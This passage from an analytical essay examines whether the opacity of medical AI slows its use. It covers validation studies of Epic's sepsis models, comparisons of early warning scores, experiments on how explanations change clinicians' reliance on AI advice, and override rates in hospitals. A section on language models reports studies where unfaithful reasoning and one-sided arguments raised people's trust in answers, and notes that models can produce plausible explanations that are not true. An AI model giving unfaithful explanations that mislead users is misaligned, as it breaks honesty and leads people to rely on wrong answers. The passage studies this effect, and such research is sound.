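Dutta and colleagues also measured the effect of the definition of sepsis on its own. They checked one set of version 2 scores, for 198,494 encounters, against three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the most common definition in research), and 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality. The model and the patients were the same each time, so the difference of 0.09 came from the definition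 alone. For comparison, the gap between Michigan's result for version 1 and the bottom of Epic's range was 0.13. Dutta and colleagues also mention an earlier study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, which matches the top of Epic's range.

### Version 2, more complex and more accurate

Epic's second version uses 66 inputs, which the company selected from 900 candidates. Its decision trees are fitted in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

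In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. They also ran version 1 silently on the same patients, so this is the best available comparison of the two versions. They set each model's threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

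| | Version 1 (regression) | Version 2 (trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Unlike version 1, it also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

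These results further weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's main example. The simpler version failed, and accuracy improved when Epic replaced it with a far more complex one.

Complexity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic changed several other things at the same time. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. Epic could have made all of these changes with a regression. All four health systems had tuned version 2 to their own patients, so Wong, Currey and colleagues cannot tell how well it works untuned.

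In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy of the model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUROC by the usual method was 0.86, well inside the range for the tuned copies. This suggests tuning is not the whole explanation, although the patients were different and version 1 had reached 0.84 at its best site.

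The results may also overstate version 2's accuracy, because it was sending live alerts at the four health systems. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then help to meet the definition of sepsis. The bias is probably small, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 in a silent test where no clinician saw the scores. So the evidence shows that a more complex model can be clearly more accurate than the regression it replaces, but not how much of the gain came from the trees.

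Version 1 was also unintelligible to the people using it, as a defender of the opacity argument can point out. It combined many facts about a patient, including diagnoses, test results and medicines, but doctors and nurses saw only a number from 0 to 100. It makes little difference to a nurse whether a regression or a thousand trees produced that number. Version 1 is therefore a fair example of staff having to rely on a tool they could not follow. But this probably isn't what made it inaccurate, because version 2 is at least as hard for nurses to follow and works better.

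### Counting every prediction

Version 2 still sends many false alarms, and researchers usually undercount them because they reduce each patient's scores to one. At Michigan, the median patient received 93 scores in one stay. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay.

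This method makes the model look more accurate in two ways. If a patient sets off three false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method leaves Monday's alarms out of the count. Also, patients with sepsis had a median stay of 6.8 days, but half of those without it left within 4.7 hours and so had little time to set off a false alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues then judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires, to spare the staff. In a simulation with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

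Others have found a smaller drop. Counting individual predictions, Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both tested tuned copies and used somewhat different methods, so 0.62 is probably too low for a hospital that has tuned the model. But false alarms were still common. At the four health systems, the positive predictive value for sepsis within 12 hours was only 3% to 5%, about the same as around Boston.

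This also applies to transparent models. A points score that a nurse recalculates every few hours would give different results depending on whether a study counted patients or predictions.

### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues collected 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the results for each tool that had more than one study.

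| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row, though the difference for deterioration is trivial. For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a hospital cannot expect the pooled figure on its own wards. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may fit their original data too closely, that patients differ, and that conditions change over time. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish bad results, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

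*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) notes that Epic had not publicly shared the structure, parameters or training procedure of its deterioration tool. The paper's independent results still almost match Epic's claim, so a vendor can evidently keep a model secret and report its accuracy honestly and correctly.

### Transparent scores against opaque models

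A model that performs as well as its vendor claims may still be worse than other available tools. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compares six warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Each score is meant to identify ward patients who will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Three are public points scores that staff can work out without a computer. Britain's Royal College of Physicians developed the best known, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The other three are proprietary AI models, including Epic's deterioration tool and eCART, an ensemble of decision trees like Epic's second sepsis model.

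The researchers set each score's threshold so that its sensitivity matched that of NEWS at 5 points. This is close to the fair comparison needed to test opacity.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Positive predictive value at matched sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary AI | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 (revised NEWS) | Public points score | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Public points score | 0.829 | 9.5% |
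| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic's deterioration tool | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS (an older score) | Public points score | 0.757 | 8.2% |

A hospital that replaced Epic's tool with NEWS would gain both transparency and accuracy. At these thresholds, NEWS flagged about 6,000 fewer patients than Epic's tool and detected 370 more of the 16,693 deteriorations.

A hospital that insisted on NEWS over eCART would give its staff many more patients to check for almost no benefit. The two caught nearly the same number of deteriorations, 14,055 for NEWS and 13,989 for eCART, but NEWS sent alerts on 115,301 patients and eCART on only 73,761, a difference of more than 40,000. One reason for caution is that AgileMD, which sells eCART, appears among the authors' affiliations.

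The study also doesn't settle Cynthia Rudin's claim that developers can usually build interpretable models about as accurate as opaque ones. A nurse can add up a NEWS score at the bedside, while eCART can use much more of the patient's record. Edelson and colleagues did not test an interpretable model built with modern methods and given the same data as eCART, and such a model might close much of the gap.

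For sepsis, the natural transparent alternative is SIRS, an old checklist based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 2 outperforms SIRS, but they cite separate research and did not run SIRS on their own patients. Because the choice of patients and sepsis definition can change an AUROC so much, this is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

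### Which failures an interpretable model would have avoided

A doctor needed only a list of the model's inputs, not a readable formula, to object to the antibiotic input, even though leakage is the failure where an interpretable model ought to help most.

In 2021 Epic denied that version 1 of the model was secret, saying that the "full mathematical formula and model inputs" were available to administrators at the hospitals that used it. If so, somebody at each of the hundreds of hospitals running the model could have looked up the antibiotic input. Perhaps nobody looked, or nobody who looked saw why it mattered. Either way, access to the formula was not enough to prevent the mistake.

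Removing the leak would not have produced a useful tool at Michigan either. Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC was 0.60, against 0.62 for Epic's model. Before treatment, it was 0.51, about chance. The researchers were not trying to build the best possible model, but the result suggests that leakage mostly hid version 1's weakness, and that the weakness came from the difficulty of spotting sepsis before doctors do.

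An interpretable model has an advantage when the leak is subtle. Version 2 lost little or no accuracy when Dutta and colleagues discarded scores from after doctors ordered antibiotics or cultures. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor is worried, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may still be detecting doctors' suspicions indirectly, or it may have less information that early. A statistician could look up the relevant weights in a short regression, but with a large set of trees she would have to find out by experiment.

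Interpretability does little to stop a model's performance from varying with the patients it is used on. The nine hospitals with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.72 all used the same fixed formula, and none could have predicted its own result by reading the formula. The AUROC of NEWS, which is fully public, also varied across the seven Yale hospitals, from 0.78 to 0.87. Epic's secret tool varied more, from 0.73 to 0.86, but eCART varied less than either, from 0.87 to 0.93.

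The same goes for definitions. If Epic trains a model to find patients whom hospitals bill for sepsis, and a hospital wants to find patients who meet Medicare's criteria, Epic and the hospital will disagree about the model's accuracy, however simple the model is. Epic could have reduced the confusion by stating publicly which definition it had used.

Secrecy did harm mainly by hiding the test results. Wong, Otles and colleagues complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Such documents can also cover a points score, so the remedy is to publish the results and let outsiders check them.

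*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, a 2021 editorial by Habib, Lin and Grant, warned about validating complex tools, and version 2 of the model is a good test of that warning. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and the Michigan study followed in 2021. Version 2 came out in November 2022, and an independent test in an emergency department appeared in 2025. Outsiders took roughly three years in both cases and used the same method, comparing scores with outcomes. This is only one pair of models, and version 1's bad reputation may have made researchers quicker to check its successor. Still, the comparison shows no sign that complexity delayed validation.

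Local tuning may be the bigger obstacle. Once hospitals retrain version 2 on their own patients, each runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. A large health system sees that many in a few months, but a small rural hospital could need years.

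## Experiments on whether explanations change the use of AI advice

Even an accurate model helps patients only if somebody acts on its output. To test whether opacity discourages people from acting, researchers can give two groups the same AI advice, explain it to only one of them, and compare how often each group follows it.

Nearly all the explanations in these experiments are post hoc, so a person who reads one may feel that she understands the model when she doesn't. Whether people use a tool depends on what they believe about it, so this false sense of understanding matters less for a forecast than it might seem. A forecaster also has to count wrong advice that people follow, because an AI's diagnosis influences a doctor who accepts it just as much when it is wrong as when it is right.

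### Patients' willingness to use medical AI

The clearest evidence that opacity deters people from using AI comes from the public. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) conclude from five experiments with 2,699 participants that people avoid medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they overrate how well they understand human doctors. In one experiment, participants rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, tried to write out the steps, then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell further for the doctor than for the algorithm.

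In two other experiments, some people saw a short explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One version for the algorithm was a simple diagram in which the patient photographs a mole, the algorithm compares it with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, and the result is "low risk" or "high risk". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use the service.

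| | Doctor | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment, no explanation | 5.18 | 4.61 | 0.6 |
| Same experiment, with explanation | 5.32 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| Other experiment, no explanation | 5.73 | 4.66 | 1.1 |
| Same experiment, with explanation | 6.07 | 5.49 | 0.6 |

The explanation closed the gap between doctor and algorithm entirely in one experiment and by about half in the other. Some of the effect may be reassurance about accuracy, since a library of known cases sounds useful for diagnosis.

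The researchers also ran a field test with Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One advertisement said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other explained that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google showed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on the second 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the first. However, clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller commitment than acting on a diagnosis.

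So opacity makes people less willing to use medical AI. But the app's algorithm was equally complex in both advertisements, and nobody who read the second could have predicted how the app would classify a given mole. If a sentence or a diagram is enough to overcome this reluctance, a vendor can add one for almost nothing, and the reluctance should not delay AI for long. Patients also have little say in many of the tools that hospitals use, such as sepsis alerts.

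### Clinicians reading explained advice

Explanations make less difference to clinicians. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. For six patients they also saw predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased for three of the six. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

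Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

If the explanations had made clinicians rely more on the AI in general, accuracy would have risen with the standard model and fallen with the biased one. If they had made clinicians more discerning, accuracy would have risen noticeably with both. It rose slightly with both, but the 2.3-point improvement with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) could easily be chance.

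According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased models openly showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians followed the bad predictions anyway. This counts against the hope that doctors will catch a model's mistakes if they can see what it relies on, though a points score would make a false rule easier to spot than a highlighted image does. The experiment also counts against the claim that doctors won't rely on systems they can't understand, because the clinicians who saw no explanation trusted the model too much and lost 11 points of accuracy.

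A second experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 American physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists, and most of the others were still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice prepared by radiologists, which participants were told came from an AI system called ChestAId. For each participant, the advice was right for about six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious part of the image, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.

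| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box helped physicians when the advice was right, but when the advice was wrong, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Physicians who saw the box also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was right, which the researchers describe as "reliance without verification". The two groups did not clearly differ in how useful they considered the advice, so people may not notice how much the form of an explanation affects them.

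Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of opacity itself, but it can compare the effect of the advice with the effect of changing the explanation. The researchers randomly varied which X-rays came with wrong advice, so the difference between the two rows is mostly the effect of the advice. Physicians were 59 to 69 points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, while a different explanation changed their accuracy by at most 7.5 points. The set-up probably exaggerated the influence of the advice, because physicians could accept a ready-made diagnosis unchanged and had no real patient to worry about.

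An explanation can also reduce the use of good advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations in clinical decision support, found that explanations improved people's performance when both the explanation and the advice were right. When the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors, people did worse. When the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with the advice. Doctors may therefore use an accurate black box less if their hospital adds poor explanations to it.

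### The pooled effect on performance

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Across 7,706 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people given the same kind of advice without them, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move an average participant up about four places in a ranking of 100 people. People given explained advice did better than people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, or about 20 places, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself rather than the explanations.

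Even the count of four places may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The kind of explanation made no significant difference overall.

The meta-analysis measures performance, though, and a forecast about influence depends on how often people follow the AI. If an explanation persuades people to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, their performance stays the same while the AI's influence grows. So although Haag's small average effect is good evidence that explanations do little to improve decisions, it is weak evidence that they hardly change reliance.

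### Why underuse is not proof of opacity

A defender of the opacity argument can point out that doctors often give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without a neural network's predictions. The network had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but on average their accuracy did not improve.

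The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model works with log odds, so that pieces of evidence can be added together:

log odds after the advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds before the advice

A perfectly rational radiologist would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own judgment. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a patient has fluid in the lungs, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply those odds by 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. With the estimated weights, she would say about 38%.

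This is a large shortfall, but the experiment provides no evidence that opacity caused it. Every radiologist saw the same kind of unexplained prediction, so we can't tell whether an explanation would have raised the 0.26. The radiologists also knew a good deal about the tool, because before starting they had read how its developers built it and how well it performed, and had looked at 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought it was inaccurate. People under-react to new evidence in many experiments that don't involve AI, so radiologists might discount a colleague's opinion just as heavily.

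Opacity may have more to do with a second mistake the researchers found. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as an independent opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a radiologist and the AI had both relied on the same shadow, the prediction added little, but the radiologist counted that evidence twice. A person who cannot tell what a prediction is based on can hardly know how much of that evidence she has already considered. But this mistake can make people follow the AI too much as well as too little. It helps explain why the AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

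Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly. Doctors' underuse of AI advice therefore doesn't have to slow the adoption of AI. If the AI is good enough, that underuse is a reason to let it decide without them.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

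A large language model is far more complex than any sepsis score, but it will explain its answer in fluent English when asked. The explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model reached the answer. If users accept such explanations anyway, they may feel that they understand the most opaque systems best.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates and difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science and mathematics, but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, half of which were wrong, and earned a small bonus for correctly judging whether the answers were right.

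Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
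| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An experiment by Palod and colleagues shows fairly well that reasons can increase reliance on AI answers, even among people who cannot check them. Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments each raised the acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. The traces made no difference to the acceptance of wrong answers. The one-sided arguments raised it by 4 points, which means very little with roughly 100 judgments behind each figure. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that both kinds of explanation make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right.

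It also shows that faithfulness matters little to readers. The one-sided arguments came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which defended the answer without access to R1's calculation. Participants nevertheless said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's real reasoning traces. In a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

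Other experiments are stronger evidence that explanations also make people rely more on wrong answers. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people given explanations relied more on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. They relied less on incorrect answers when given links to sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations increased people's understanding of an AI system and their trust in it, but people also relied on it too much. The researchers think the greater understanding and trust partly explain this.

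Doctors seem harder to persuade than lay people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin disease, in which some of the explanations came from language models. Lay people became more prone to automation bias, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to hospitals. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some worked without AI, and the rest had advice from GPT-4, now a fairly old model. The advice was either a short answer with little or no explanation, a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief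 comment on each.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw short answers. But asking GPT-4 to argue step by step had also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in this format and 15 with short answers, so the radiologists had slightly better advice as well as longer explanations. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although that analysis left out the cases where its advice made the most difference.

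Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons | Short answer | Step-by-step argument | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis right, reasons flawed | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

In the first and last rows, the step-by-step argument made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with GPT-4. Where the diagnosis was right but the reasons were flawed, it raised agreement by 13 points, so the mistakes did not put radiologists off. The list of five had a worse effect, because radiologists usually adopted its first suggestion even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of named diseases looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. The exact percentages are unreliable because some come from only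 a few cases and the cases differ between formats.

### From one decision to a whole hospital

The experiments suggest that opacity usually makes people use AI advice a little less, and that the effect is larger for the public than for clinicians. Among Palod and colleagues' participants, a one-sided argument raised the share of all answers that people accepted from 57% to 66%. For clinicians, a difference of a few percentage points seems more likely, and the evidence is also consistent with no difference. No experiment on clinicians has shown an overall effect close to the 15-point gap in override rates on the invented ward described earlier.

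Even a small effect would matter if it were permanent, but a language model can easily produce a plausible explanation for almost any answer, and the explanation doesn't have to be true to reassure users. So as more AI systems talk, ordinary users' discomfort with black boxes will probably do less to slow AI down, even if nobody learns to understand the systems themselves.

These experiments all test one person making one decision, usually within a few minutes. A nurse on a ward uses the same tool for months and finds out which of its warnings were false. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may help people learn which features of a case matter and when to rely on the AI rather than themselves. If so, a short experiment would miss much of their value. Opacity might then hinder users more over a year than in a short experiment,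 because they would be slower to learn when to trust the AI. But it might hinder them less if they could learn this from the results alone.

Hospitals may be more cautious than the people who work in them. In every experiment on clinicians, the researchers chose the tool and provided it. Nobody needed a purchasing committee's approval or risked a lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis. A hospital's lawyer might reject an unexplained system that all of its doctors would happily use. To test this, researchers would have to offer some hospitals an explained version of a tool and others an unexplained version, then compare how many bought it, which none of these experiments did.

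AI can also reach patients without a hospital's approval. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial in a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot, which tended to steer them away from medication and towards diagnostic tests. Decisions in the consulting room shifted in the same direction. The trial did not vary how the chatbot explained its advice, so it cannot show the effect of opacity. But the chatbot changed patients' treatment without doctors having to choose it, validate it or understand how it worked.

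## How often clinicians override AI in practice

Poly and colleagues found in their review that doctors override most of the simple warnings they get when prescribing drugs. A typical warning comes from a rule that compares the prescribed dose with a maximum, which any doctor can follow. A high override rate for an AI tool therefore isn't by itself evidence that opacity deters people.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. During that time, 611 doctors entered about 748,000 medication orders and received 102,887 alerts. They overrode 64% of the alerts, usually by completing the order without making the suggested change. To avoid interrupting doctors, the hospital had displayed the alerts as a line of text in the order form.

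The override rate depended heavily on the patient. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent cases and 69% for the least urgent. They overrode 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. Junior doctors overrode 64% and senior faculty 56%, although one might expect experienced doctors to ignore more alerts because they already know the information in them. The same rules produced all of these alerts, so opacity probably doesn't explain the differences.

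The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding drug warnings in Poly and colleagues' review were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who gives either reason has understood the warning and disagrees about what to do. But some warnings do not make clear why they appeared, and Poly and colleagues list this among the causes of excessive overrides.

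### A clot detector that radiologists came to accept

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists at eight sites of an American health system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022 to detect pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. Their data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, but only 62,915 of the scans were taken after the AI was introduced.

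The detector is a neural network that gives a yes-or-no output. When it finds a clot, the radiologist sees an orange alert and a preview of the relevant image, with a heat map over the suspicious region. The heat map shows where the network found something but not why it classified it as a clot.

Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. The vendor improved the interface during the study, mainly by building the alerts further into the radiologists' software, but the detector's core function stayed the same, so the network was presumably just as opaque as before. Distrust of an unfamiliar black box may explain some of the early rejections, but if so, much of it wore off within two years.

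Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or developed automation bias. The hospital may also have encouraged agreement, since a radiologist who overrules a correct alert risks a lawsuit. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that hospitals should compare each radiologist's rate of agreement with the tool's known accuracy. If a tool is right on 95 of 100 results and a radiologist accepts 99 of them, the radiologist has accepted at least four errors. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't make this comparison because their only record of whether a patient had a clot is the radiologist's own report.

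Follow-up scans offer limited evidence on whether radiologists were right to reject clots the AI had flagged. Among patients scanned again within 30 days of a rejection, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Many of the rejections were therefore probably right, but these percentages seem to come from only a few dozen patients, and a clot on the second scan could be a new one.

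The heat map does not seem to have led radiologists to accept the AI's findings. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the key image for only about a third of alerts. Radiologists who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with the AI about 81% of the time, while those who did so for 26% agreed 91% of the time. If seeing the evidence persuaded radiologists, agreement should have risen steadily with how often they looked. However, radiologists could choose how often to look, and some may have glanced at the preview without moving the cursor over it.

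Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others rejected almost none. Part of this spread is chance, because the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so saw roughly seven flagged clots a year. At that volume, two or three rejections would make a radiologist look very sceptical.

A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI had much influence. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before they had the AI and in 10.3% afterwards. The mix of patients changed too, so the comparison is rough, but radiologists would probably have found most of the flagged clots themselves. A forecaster needs to know how many decisions an AI changes, and that number can be close to zero even when doctors accept nearly all of its findings.

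### Responses to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) studied two years of its use at five hospitals, where it flagged 31,591 patient encounters. In 89% of them, a doctor or other senior clinician recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from most earlier systems.

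Clinicians confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed 62%, nearly the same share as the Seoul doctors overrode. The researchers later used medical records to check which patients had met the criteria for sepsis. The table uses their figures, with the approximate numbers calculated by subtraction.

| | Clinician confirmed | Clinician dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 | about 7,600 |
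| No sepsis | about 5,300 | about 15,400 | about 20,600 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

Roughly seven in eight dismissals were therefore correct. Clinicians dismissed about 75% of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones, so they could tell the two apart, though not perfectly.

TREWS may also have sped up treatment. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. This difference probably overstates the benefit, because clinicians confirm alerts most readily when symptoms are obvious, and they would treat those patients quickly anyway.

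Henry, Adams and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high response rate. TREWS was fairly accurate, sent few alerts and was part of the ordinary patient record. It also showed some context for each alert to avoid presenting it as a "black box". The researchers did not test these reasons separately. One of the senior researchers is also affiliated with the company Bayesian Health.

Interviews with users offer little evidence that avoiding a black box was important. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. The system could show which factors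 mattered most, but they had little time to look. They trusted it because they had seen it work, because colleagues or department heads recommended it, or because they knew how its developers had tested it. One doctor wanted to know whether the patient population in those tests "looks like the patients that I'm treating".

All the interviewees used the system, so the sample may have missed clinicians who avoided it because they could not understand it. The interviewees may also have misjudged what influenced them. Still, they used an opaque tool for life-threatening cases and did not see its opacity as a serious obstacle.

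Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives a far lower figure for Epic's sepsis model, writing that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Mirugwe cites Edelson and colleagues, but they compared the accuracy of deterioration scores at Yale and did not study how staff responded to sepsis alerts, so the figure must come from somewhere else. Mirugwe also mistakes an AUROC of 0.87 for the share of high-risk patients that Epic's model identified, which is a further reason not to rely on the 13%.

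Even if the 13% figure is right, it is a response rate, so the comparable figure for TREWS is 89% rather than 38%. Staff could not follow the reasoning of either tool, so something other than opacity would have to explain a gap that large. Mirugwe attributes the low response rate to alert fatigue and the burden on staff as much as to the model's failings.

### Three radiology departments with equally opaque tools

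The radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed were much more troubled by opacity. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months with 40 radiologists in the three departments. Each department used a neural network that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests. The radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the AI's, which differed from theirs in most cases.

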